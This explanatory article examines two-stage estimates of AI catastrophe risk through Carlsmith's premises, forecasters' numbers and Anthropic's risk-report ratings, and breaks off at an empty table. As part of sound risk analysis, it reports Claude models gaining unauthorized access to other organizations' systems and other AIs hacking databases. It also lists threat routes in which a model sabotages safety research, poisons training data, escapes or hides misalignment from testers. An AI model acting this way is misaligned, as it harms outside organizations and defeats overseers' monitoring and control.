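# Two-stage estimates of AI catastrophe risk: the chance that a misaligned model is deployed, times the chance of catastrophe if it is

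## What does a two-stage estimate of AI risk multiply together?

A two-stage estimate of AI risk multiplies two probabilities. The first is the chance that a developer trains and deploys an AI model with dangerous aims that the developer did not intend. The second is the chance of catastrophe if that happens. Forecasters often estimate the danger from advanced AI this way, and some AI companies use a similar split when they judge their own models. Most of the difficulty is in defining the event that each probability refers to.

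Suppose a company is about to release a model. Its safety staff estimate a 5% chance that the model is misaligned and, if it is, a 2% chance of a catastrophe over the next few years. Multiplying these gives 0.1%, or one in a thousand. These figures are invented and will serve as the base example throughout.

### What counts as misaligned, deployed and catastrophic

A misaligned model here means one disposed to pursue aims its developer did not intend, in a way that could cause serious harm. Such a model may never act on that disposition. Models that aren't misaligned can also cause harm, by making a mistake or obeying a malicious user.

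Published definitions of misalignment differ, sometimes within one company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A model with coherent misaligned goals would act on them consistently across a wide range of ordinary interactions. A model with context-dependent misalignment takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of interactions and does nothing elsewhere to further or hide it. By August, the company had redefined misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation", a definition that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and mostly welcomes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The computation must be able to plausibly influence the model's output, and a reasonable person who fully understood it must find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company wrote for the model. Under this definition, a single such computation in a single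 context counts as misalignment. A 5% estimate for coherent misaligned goals is therefore not directly comparable to a 5% estimate for misaligned computations.

Deployment conditions are how widely people use a model, what it can access, and which safeguards surround it. Two illustrative cases in Anthropic's February report show how much these conditions affect the risk. The company would consider catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people reviewed and reworked all of the models' output. It would consider such sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though the likelihood would also depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them.

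"Catastrophe" needs a threshold too. Anthropic uses the word for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilization of global systems, and does not adopt the specific thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) covers three permanent outcomes: human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical definition meant to separate catastrophic results from merely disappointing ones. It uses two reference points: the value people would have had if nobody had deployed the AI agent, and the typically far lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. It defines catastrophe as the undoing of benefits that past human effort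 had secured.

A model can be misaligned without causing a catastrophe. In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The company judged the behavior misaligned but narrow in scope, and nothing close to a catastrophe followed.

### The chain rule

Write M for the event that a developer trains and deploys a misaligned model, and H for a catastrophe in which AI plays a part. P(M) is then the first-stage credence, where "credence" means a degree of belief. P(H given M) is the conditional harm probability: how likely the catastrophe is once a misaligned model is in use under stated conditions. The chain rule of probability connects them:

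P(M and H) = P(M) × P(H given M)

Counting possible futures shows why the two chances are multiplied. Suppose the company's staff consider 10,000 futures equally plausible. The model is misaligned in 5% of them, or 500, and 2% of those 500 end in catastrophe. That leaves 10 catastrophic futures out of 10,000, or 0.1%.

At no point did the count assume that M and H are independent. They had better not be, since the whole worry is that misalignment makes catastrophe more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki use the same rule one step further along, multiplying the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe by the probability that it becomes permanent, and they state that the product "requires no independence assumption". Independence would matter only if someone multiplied P(M) by the overall chance of catastrophe, P(H), the way one multiplies the chances of two coin tosses. The 2% therefore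 has to describe the 500 futures in which the model is misaligned. A member of staff who instead pictures a typical release, in which the model is probably fine, and asks how likely that is to end badly has estimated something else. (Multiplying averages, taken over several models or several forecasters, brings in errors of its own.)

The rule extends to longer chains. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies it to six premises, each conditional on the ones before. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to criminals who use AI in cyberattacks. The model breaks an attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and treats every tactic as necessary, so that one failure ends the attack. Each tactic then needs only a probability of success given success at the previous one, and the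 product is the probability that the whole attack works. These factors cannot be rearranged to give other probabilities, such as the chance of success at one tactic given success at some other.

Sienicki and Sienicki require both events to belong to the same set of possible futures, with the same deployment context and time span. This condition is easy to break. If the 5% refers to one company's next model and the 2% to a decade of misaligned models across the industry, multiplying them does not give the probability of any event. Sienicki and Sienicki also call the product of the two probabilities an accounting identity, which proves nothing about causes. P(H given M) includes every catastrophe of the stated kind that happens in a future with a misaligned model, even if that model did not contribute to it. Reading the 0.1% as risk *from* misalignment therefore requires a separate account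 of how the model would cause the catastrophe.

### A belief about one model is not a failure rate

When the company releases its model, the model either has the bad disposition or lacks it. The 5%, unlike the 2%, measures the staff's uncertainty about which is true, so it can change even if the model doesn't. Something like this happened to Anthropic's published rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment, which rose from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company cited uncertainty after a run of incident disclosures, but maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The rating covers overall risk, not just P(M), and the company had newer models by August, but it attributed the increase to lower confidence in its own arguments.

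The 2%, by contrast, is a forecast about a situation that will probably never arise. It depends on many things that are still undecided at release, such as how many customers sign up, what permissions they grant, and who reads the logs. The company can change some of these after training by restricting access or adding review, which changes P(H given M) for the same model, so an estimate of P(H given M) is incomplete without the deployment conditions it assumes.

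In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, the AI safety group Redwood Research warns that misalignment may also arise and spread after training, while models are in use. It expects the danger to grow as companies give models lasting memory or let them keep learning. M is then best read as covering the whole period of use, so P(M) depends partly on deployment conditions as well. P(M) is still a credence about what is true of one particular deployment.

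A reader may mistake "5%" next to the word "failure" for a failure rate, meaning that the model goes wrong in one use out of twenty. Real failure rates behave very differently. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times, it will fail about a thousand times. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, because even a very small failure rate can mean many failures over millions of uses. But if the failures are independent, their number is predictable. In this example it would almost always fall between 900 and 1,100, and the operator could count the failures, plan for them and see whether the rate was improving.

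A 5% credence in a bad disposition offers no such regularity, because all copies of a model run on the same learned parameters. If each of a thousand copies had its own separate 5% chance of being bad, about fifty would be bad, and the chance that all were sound would be practically zero. When they share one disposition, the average is still fifty, but the actual number is either zero, with 95% probability, or a thousand. Context-dependent misalignment combines both kinds of probability. If the flaw exists, every copy has it, but it shows only in certain circumstances, so the failure rate depends on how often users produce them.

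Because of this difference, a billion uneventful uses can establish an ordinary failure rate very well but are weaker evidence about a disposition that the model might be holding back. Anthropic concedes in its February report that a model could in principle be misaligned, conclude that it must avoid being caught, and do nothing noticeable for many months after release. The company thinks models at or below the current frontier are very unlikely to reach that point without earlier failures giving warning, but that is a judgment about how misalignment develops, and the uneventful uses could not establish it.

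### The branch without a misaligned model

The product covers only the futures that contain a misaligned model. The total probability of catastrophe has a second term:

P(H) = P(M) × P(H given M) + P(not M) × P(H given not M)

Suppose the chance of catastrophe without a misaligned model is 0.05%, again an invented figure. Although this is only a fortieth of the 2%, it applies in the 95% of cases where no misaligned model is deployed, so it contributes 0.0475%. The total risk is then 0.1475%, or about 0.15%, so the two-stage product leaves out almost a third of it.

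Sienicki and Sienicki discuss several causes in that branch, including harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive pressure to deploy, none of which requires a misaligned model. Their formula has a matching second term for permanent disasters that happen without an acute catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human control over institutions. They insist that anyone who drops this term must explicitly assume its probability is zero. Similarly, a forecaster can report 0.1% as the risk through misalignment, but reporting it as the risk from AI assumes, usually without saying so, that P(H given not M) is zero.

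The size of the omitted branch depends partly on how "deployed" is defined. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, and its risk report also covers models that it runs only internally. If "deployed" means "released to the public", a misaligned model that did its damage during internal use would fall under "not M", and the product would leave out the kind of event it was meant to cover.

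With both branches filled in, we can also calculate the chance that a misaligned model had been deployed if a catastrophe did happen. This requires the total as well as the product: 0.1% divided by 0.1475% is about 68%. Making the coin-toss mistake would mean multiplying 5% by the overall 0.1475%, which gives about 0.007%, roughly a fourteenth of the correct product.

### What people use the figure for

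Multiplying the two probabilities gives forecasters a number they can compare with other risks, and estimating them separately shows where forecasters disagree. One forecaster may put the chance that a misaligned model is deployed at 5% and the chance of catastrophe if it is at 2%, while another puts them at 0.2% and 50%. Both arrive at a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but they would want different precautions because they disagree about how likely such a deployment is and how well the world would cope with it.

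A developer can use a two-stage estimate to help decide whether to deploy a model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a company called RobotCorp. It requires the probability of harm without human malice to be below 1 in 20,000, and splits that limit equally between scheming by AI agents and mistakes, at 1 in 40,000 each. Mistakes, which can happen without a misaligned model, are therefore counted separately. The base example's probability of 1 in 1,000 is forty times a limit of 1 in 40,000. The company could get below the limit by lowering P(M) alone to less than 0.125%, lowering P(H given M) alone to less than 0.05%, or lowering each by a smaller factor.

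Anthropic's February decision was looser and mostly qualitative. The company argued first that its model was unlikely to have dangerous goals, then that its safeguards would contain the remaining risk, and judged the combined risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". It then concluded that the benefits of its development and deployment outweighed the risks across all its threat categories. Its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview is divided similarly, with one overall assessment of alignment and another of monitoring and security, followed by a discussion of specific routes to harm.

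The split also helps people choose between preventing misalignment and limiting its damage. Halving either factor cuts the product from 0.1% to 0.05%, so judged by the product alone, the cheaper option is better. But the two options can have different effects on the total risk, which also includes mistakes and misuse. Halving P(M) lowers the total from 0.1475% to about 0.099%. If stricter access and better monitoring halve the damage from misalignment, they might also halve the harm from mistakes and misuse, which would lower the total to about 0.074%. Preventing misalignment entirely would still leave a 0.05% risk from mistakes and misuse.

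Such comparisons have to use the products, not the conditional figure alone. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why in their own setting. A measure that mainly prevents recoverable catastrophes can lower the overall risk while raising the conditional probability of a permanent outcome, because the catastrophes that remain are worse on average.

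## Which published forecasts have this form, and what numbers do they give?

Few published forecasts multiply exactly two numbers. The best documented, Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, multiplies six, so a reader who wants two stages has to choose where to split them into two groups. Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates for the same argument, so readers can see which stage they disagree about.

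### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely power-seeking AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning, roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what power over people would let them do.

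| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, if the premises above are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
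| Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The labels come from Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which restates the premises but leaves out the conditions needed to multiply their probabilities. For instance, the 40% for disempowerment is the chance if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

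The 65% for possibility is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's research, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He gives 80% for incentives because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very useful for many tasks. Most of the remaining 20% is for the possibility that collections of specialized systems will do the work instead.

The difficulty of alignment was harder to judge. Building a system that would never seek power on any input looked very hard, but developers only need one that behaves well on the inputs it receives. Ordinary testing should expose many problems, and companies have reasons, such as liability and public backlash, not to release a system they have doubts about. But a system might pretend to be better aligned than it is, or competitive pressure might lead a company to release a system it has doubts about.

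If alignment proves that difficult, Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to go ahead and put pressure on the rest, so he gives power-seeking 65%. The other 35% covers futures in which smaller accidents give enough warning or the systems are too limited to do a trillion dollars of damage. That much damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the loss of all human power, so he gives disempowerment 40%. He gives the last premise 95%, though he gave it little thought.

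The product rounds to 5%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises. He calls the estimate unstable. It moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and low and high values for the premises gave results of about 1% and 40%. (He also acknowledges the charge that long chains of premises bias estimates downward.)

On the same credences, about 79 of the other 95 percentage points come from futures in which APS systems aren't feasible (35), nobody has a strong incentive to build them (13), or aligned systems aren't much harder to build than misaligned ones (31). Fewer than 16 points come from futures in which none of these is true and the world still avoids catastrophe. Most of the estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore comes from the dangerous situation never arising, rather than from people handling it well.

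In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10% but left the six credences in the text unchanged. Faster AI progress alone would not explain the increase, because even if the credence that such AI will be possible were 100%, the other five would multiply to only 7.9%. The credence in a later premise, or the allowance for other scenarios, must also have risen.

Carlsmith's newest figure comes from *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (late 2025), where he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This estimate has no stages or end date, and it isn't limited to power-seeking systems. It is compatible with his 2022 figure and with one several times higher.

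### Six premises as two stages

Splitting the six premises into two consecutive groups and multiplying the probabilities within each group gives a two-stage estimate. Splitting after alignment difficulty gives 20.8% × 24.7%, and splitting after power-seeking gives 13.5% × 38%. The product is 5.1% both times, but someone who saw only the second factor would think the world's chances of coping were noticeably worse with the later split.

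Neither cut isolates P(M). The alignment-difficulty premise compares how hard two kinds of system are to build. It could be true even if every developer took the harder route or waited, so that no misaligned system was deployed. Deployment enters only with the power-seeking premise, which also requires a trillion dollars of damage. The first factor therefore leaves out deployment if the cut comes before that premise, and includes the damage if the cut comes after it. The later cut resembles the split in Sienicki and Sienicki, where the first factor is already the probability of a catastrophe.

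Getting the missing number would require splitting the power-seeking premise. As an invented example, suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody deploys a misaligned APS system if the first three premises are true. The first stage is then 18.7% and the second 27.4%, and their product is still 5.1%. Carlsmith gives no figure for this chance, so anyone who quotes "Carlsmith's P(M)" has supplied part of it themselves.

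An appendix to the same report has a shorter version that is closer to two stages. It puts possibility at 65%, alignment difficulty at 35%, and the chance that deployed misaligned systems then disempower humans on the scale of an existential catastrophe at 20%. Multiplying the first two gives 22.8% for the first stage, and multiplying that by 20% gives 4.6%, which Carlsmith also rounds to 5%. Alignment difficulty is lower in the short version because it doesn't assume strong incentives, and without them a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying.

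The two versions are slightly inconsistent. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three in the short version, so the short version should give at least 5.1%, but it gives 4.6%. Carlsmith says that small differences are in the noise. Since one person's two estimates of the same risk in the same document differ by half a percentage point, a difference of that size between two forecasters means very little.

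### Which stage the reviewers dispute

The table below combines eleven of the twelve reviewers' numbers into two stages in the same way, with the split after alignment difficulty. The twelfth reviewer, who was anonymous, gave no figure for alignment difficulty but put the overall risk below 0.001%. All the estimates are for 2070.

| Reviewer | Up to alignment difficulty | From there to catastrophe | Stated overall risk | Compared with Carlsmith |
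|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 81% | 95% | above 77% | both stages far higher |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 52% | 84% | 65% | both higher |
| Eli Lifland | 44% | 68% | 30% | both higher |
| Ben Levinstein | 32% | 36% | 12% | both somewhat higher |
| Neel Nanda | 23% | 40% | 9% | second higher |
| Carlsmith | 21% | 25% | 5% | |
| Christian Tarsney | 22% | 16% | 3.5% | second lower |
| David Wallace | 2.4% | 71% | 2% | first far lower, second far higher |
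| Anonymous | 36% | 6% | 2% | first higher, second far lower |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 8% | 6.5% | 0.5% | both lower |
| Ben Garfinkel | 3.6% | 11% | 0.4% | both lower |
| David Thorstad | 0.015% | 0.15% | 0.00002% | both far lower |

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used only three numbers: 85% for possibility, 95% for something like alignment difficulty, and 95% for existential catastrophe after that. He expects civilization to respond so incompetently that people could fail at alignment even if it is not especially hard. He also puts little hope in warnings, because he thinks few AI failures would be both large enough to alarm everyone and small enough to correct.

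Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both put the risk at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace, a philosopher, thinks the dangerous situation is unlikely to arise by 2070 but would probably end in disempowerment if it did. The anonymous reviewer thinks the situation is more likely than Carlsmith does, but gives it only a 10% chance of leading to a trillion dollars of damage, because accidents along the way should prompt corrections. Since this reviewer already expects the world to cope, better alignment research would do little to reassure them.

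Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith give identical credences for incentives, alignment difficulty and power-seeking, so their disagreement is narrower than one would guess from their totals. Aschenbrenner expects AI to arrive later, thinks correction is easier, and gives only even odds that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, since the systems' values might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours.

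Timing accounts for much of the first-stage disagreement. Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, Aschenbrenner 25% and Garfinkel 30%. These credences now look the least accurate. In Dwarkesh Patel's August 2026 interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. If the chance that APS systems are feasible is set to 100% and nothing else changes, Wallace's risk rises from about 2% to 17%, more than double the 7.9% that Carlsmith's numbers give on the same assumption. Garfinkel's rises only to about 1.4%, because he also thought it plausible that developers could select for systems that don't seek power. There is therefore little reason in 2026 to be reassured by a low total that came from long timelines, though there may still be reason to be reassured by one that came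 from optimism about alignment.

Some forecasters give a total risk that differs from the product of their premises' probabilities. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Lifland's multiply to 30%, which he raised to between 35% and 40% to cover any existential catastrophe involving AI.

Thorstad's figure of about one in five million comes mainly from 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. Thorstad's 2026 paper develops the objection behind numbers like these. It considers a common argument whose two premises roughly match the two stages. The first premise is that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. The second is that such agents would probably pursue some values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The second premise covers only what the agents would pursue, so a full estimate of P(H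 given M) would also have to include the chance that they succeed.

Thorstad objects that the argument depends on a much stronger kind of misalignment than most evidence supports. An agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, so on a loose definition the first premise is almost certainly true, but it then gives hardly any reason to expect disempowerment. If "misaligned" instead means giving far too little weight to human disempowerment, the second premise is easier to defend and the first much harder. In the two-stage estimate, a looser definition raises P(M) and lowers P(H given M). A forecaster who uses the loose definition for P(M) and the strict one for P(H given M) can therefore overestimate the risk, even if both numbers look reasonable.

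Thorstad notes that many published examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal come from very simple ones, such as an agent that collected keys and ignored the chests it was supposed to open. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the model refused to give everyone tumors for the sake of research. But a model's stated view of an act is weak evidence that it won't commit it. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forum post from August 2026, cites AI systems that hacked into other parties' databases and admitted that such actions were wrong. Thorstad does not defend a number as low as one in five million. He argues that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking don't establish their conclusion, which is compatible with a risk of several percent.

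### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Greenblatt (2025) gives the most detailed recent conditional figures. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* describes five levels of effort to prevent an AI takeover and estimates the risk of takeover at each. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled transition. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on preventing takeover. Under Plan D, the work falls to a small team with limited computing power inside a company. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people at each company trying to put safety measures in place. Plan E has almost no dedicated effort.

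On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Charbel Raphael set out the chance of each plan, multiplied it by the takeover risk, and added up the results:

| Plan | Chance of this plan | Takeover risk under it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | 10% | 13% | 1.3% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| D | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | 100% | | 38.15% |

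Each row multiplies two probabilities. The first is the chance of a certain level of effort, not the chance that a misaligned model is deployed. The second is the takeover risk at that level of effort, which already combines both stages. Plan D's 45% could mean a 50% chance that a misaligned model is in use and a 90% chance of takeover if so, or the reverse, and the table doesn't show which. The estimated takeover risk depends strongly on the conditions in which companies build and use AI, and is more than ten times as high under Plan E as under Plan A. Plan D accounts for over half of the total. If the risk under Plan D were 20%, as it is under Plan C, the total would fall to about 27%.

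This 38% is more than seven times Carlsmith's 5%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Carlsmith's stops at 2070 and includes a 35% chance that APS systems don't become feasible by then. The table has no end date, and its five plans add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a future without powerful AI. Removing Carlsmith's premise about feasibility makes the comparison fairer and raises his figure to 7.9%, but the 38% is still almost five times as high. The two estimates also measure different outcomes, but this explains little of the gap, since Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Most of the gap is probably real disagreement, some of it with a 2021 position that Carlsmith himself abandoned within about a year.

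In July 2025, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, gave roughly even odds that things go well even if humanity stays reckless about AI. The other 50% is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe if a misaligned model is deployed. His condition is again how people behave, not whether a model is misaligned, and things could fail to go well in many ways short of a takeover.

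*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the stages in a different order. It multiplies the probability that transformative AI arrives (p₁), the probability that it takes over (p₂), and the probability that its goals are misaligned with humanity's long-run flourishing (p₃). A second path covers an AI that takes over with good goals but that people can't correct, with probability p₄. The total is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

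The chain rule allows any order, but the order changes what the numbers mean. p₃ is the chance of misalignment *given* a takeover. It should normally be much higher than the chance that a newly deployed model is misaligned, because misaligned systems are more likely to take over. In the base example, conditioning on a catastrophe raised the chance of misalignment from 5% to 68%. A forecaster who used a first-stage credence of 5% for p₃ would greatly underestimate the risk.

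*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the August 2026 post mentioned above, uses an even longer chain. The podcaster Liron Shapira had listed eleven claims and argued that anyone who rejects AI doom must accept at least one of them. The post assigns a probability to each claim and arrives at a 42.2% risk. One of these probabilities is close to a direct estimate of the second stage. If a misaligned artificial general intelligence emerges, the post gives humans a 30% chance of identifying it and stopping it from taking over. The remaining 70% chance of failure is an upper limit on this chain's conditional risk of doom, because other claims concern whether such an AI would try to take over everything and whether it would spare people.

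The headline figure of 17.42% is a weighted average, with 40% of the weight on the chain's result of 42.2% and 60% on 0.88%, the median answer of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. These two numbers describe different events. The author treats the 42.2% as the chance of doom by 2050, while the 0.88% is the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by then. A year earlier, the author's chain gave 37.5% but the headline figure was only 3.38%, so most of the rise came from the author marking the chain's result down less.

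## How do AI developers use the decomposition to judge their own models?

Anthropic judges its models with a longer version of the two-stage estimate. The misalignment section of its August 2026 Risk Report covers three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, Anthropic estimates how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the company's safeguards would fail to prevent. Forecasters such as Carlsmith give numbers, but Anthropic answers in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which it combines into an overall rating of "low".

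### The three factors

The section focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from these models' misaligned computations, minus whatever its safeguards prevent. "Expected" is meant statistically, so a 1% chance of some harm counts a hundredth as much as the same harm would if it were certain.

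Anthropic treats two parts of this total separately. One is misalignment that somebody creates on purpose, for instance by planting bad training data. The company rates that risk "low" because it thinks creating such misalignment unnoticed would be hard and few people would want to.

The other part is harm by a route Anthropic hasn't listed. Anthropic lists eight routes. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. It could help a future misaligned model by hiding flaws in code or by poisoning training data. It could escape and run elsewhere, or keep running unnoticed inside the company. Or it could undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government. Anthropic claims that this threat modeling is "sufficient". Mowshowitz disagrees, because preparing for these eight threats shows little about how the company would handle one it hasn't listed.

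The rest is what Anthropic calls covered risk, and the company divides it again. Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it probably exists, and otherwise unknown. Pervasive misalignment appears over a broad range of inputs. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough that training and testing could plausibly miss them. Unknown misalignment matters here only if it is severe, meaning that it could contribute to one of the eight routes. This gives a sum of three terms:

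Covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Each term is a product of three factors:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

The probability is P(M) for one kind of misalignment, and the other two factors multiply to give P(H given M). In the base example, the 2% could come from a 20% chance of catastrophe if the company had no safeguards, combined with safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm, since 20% × 10% = 2%. The overall product is still 0.1%. The extra split shows how much the company is relying on its safeguards, and how much on the model being unable to do much damage anyway.

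The last factor is the fraction of harm, not of incidents, that safeguards fail to prevent. If safeguards stop nine attempts out of ten, but the tenth accounts for 90% of the harm all ten would have caused, the unmitigated fraction is 90%.

Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but sees no way to calculate the result. Anthropic doesn't calculate it either, and uses the formula mainly as a list of the claims it has to argue for.

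### The ratings

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm if it does | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (one rating for probability and harm together) | Included in the rating at left | Likely |

Anthropic's P(M) is different in each row. Under the August definition, one bad computation in one context counts as misalignment, so the probability that the company's models are misaligned is effectively 100%. Severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely". This is Thorstad's point about loose and strict definitions, and by keeping the rows separate Anthropic avoids combining the probability from one definition with the harm from another.

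When a deployed model is known to be misaligned, the case for low risk depends entirely on the second stage, the chance that catastrophe follows. Anthropic finds the misbehavior it has seen concerning but not catastrophic. It thinks the models were mostly trying too hard to finish a task, and it has found no sign of hidden aims. It cautions that a model deliberately doing poor research is hard to catch. It had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of one cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5.

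The evidence on context-dependent misalignment is similar to the evidence on pervasive misalignment, but weaker, because tests are more likely to miss rare behavior. Anthropic says it is less confident here. It argues that the harm would be low because a model would have to get many things right to complete any of the eight routes, and it judges that current models aren't capable enough to do so.

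Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much safer than the pervasive kind, and thinks it might be more dangerous. It could appear only when a model is confident that nobody is testing it, or when the model has a great deal to gain. A flaw that shows up in one conversation in a million would then do most of its harm in the most important conversations. Anthropic concedes part of this by including in its list of limitations the possibility that such misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

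### One row depends almost entirely on its first factor

Anthropic doesn't rate the expected harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, so a cautious reader has to assume the worst. The safeguards don't lower the risk much. If "somewhat likely" means that they would prevent 60% of the harm, 40% of the risk remains. A thousandfold reduction would then require the probability of such misalignment to be 1 in 400, so the reassurance depends almost entirely on the judgment that it is "very unlikely".

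Anthropic treats widespread, undetected misalignment as the worst case, and it too relies more on this being improbable than on being able to contain it. Mowshowitz rejects even "somewhat likely", because such misalignment would already have got past the company's checks.

Anthropic has four arguments for "very unlikely", and on its own ratings none of them is enough alone:

- Earlier, less capable models that the company trained in similar ways showed no severe pervasive misalignment, which makes it "unlikely" in the new ones.
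- When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were not subtle. This makes unknown pervasive misalignment "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training these models received produced it.
- Given the results of the company's alignment assessment, its presence is "unlikely".

Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they draw on separate evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff start from a credence of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each argument divides the odds by three. Four separate arguments bring the odds down to 1 to 324, a probability of about 0.3%. If the four overlap so much that they count as only two, the odds are 1 to 36 and the probability is 2.7%, about nine times as high.

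These pieces of evidence may overlap, because the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment both count only if the company would have noticed severe misalignment. To argue that it would have, the company relies on a separate claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz also worries that a company that knows what it will measure ends up training for the measurement. Claude raised the same concern in its review of the assessment, which Anthropic included in the report. Mowshowitz still agrees that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but for the simpler reason that people would probably have noticed something so widespread.

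Anthropic expects pervasive misalignment to show up in training or testing, so an unnoticed flaw is, almost by definition, more likely to be context-dependent. A reader who accepts this should move some suspicion to the third row of the table rather than drop it.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's argument supports the conclusion that the covered risk is very low, but the company rated it "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It cited those incidents again in its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic adjusted the overall estimate at the end and did not attribute the change to any single factor.

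Such a change can be reasonable. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if the company's arguments are sound and 1% if they aren't. Staff who are 99% confident in the arguments should put the risk at about 0.02%. If a run of surprises lowers their confidence to 90%, the figure rises to about 0.11%, more than five times as high, although they have learned nothing new about any particular factor. Even a small chance that the arguments are wrong can add more to the total than the risk that remains if they are right.

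If only the total risk rating changes, a reader can't tell whether the company has lost confidence in its tests of the model, its view of the likely damage or its safeguards, and so doesn't know what would bring the rating back down.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that the total risk must be at least as large as its largest part, and Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low". The total therefore could not be "very low", whatever the other arguments showed. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call it "medium", but notes that nobody has strictly defined any of these terms.

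The February and August ratings also cover different events. In February, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage, which included damage from honest mistakes in high-stakes situations. In August, it excluded such mistakes. This change alone should have lowered the rating or left it the same, so the rise from "very low" to "low" may understate how much the company's view of misalignment shifted.

### What happens when the factors are words

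The table below replaces Anthropic's words with invented numbers. The harm column gives the chance of a catastrophe if the company had no safeguards.

| Kind of misalignment | Occurs | Catastrophe if so | Left unmitigated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
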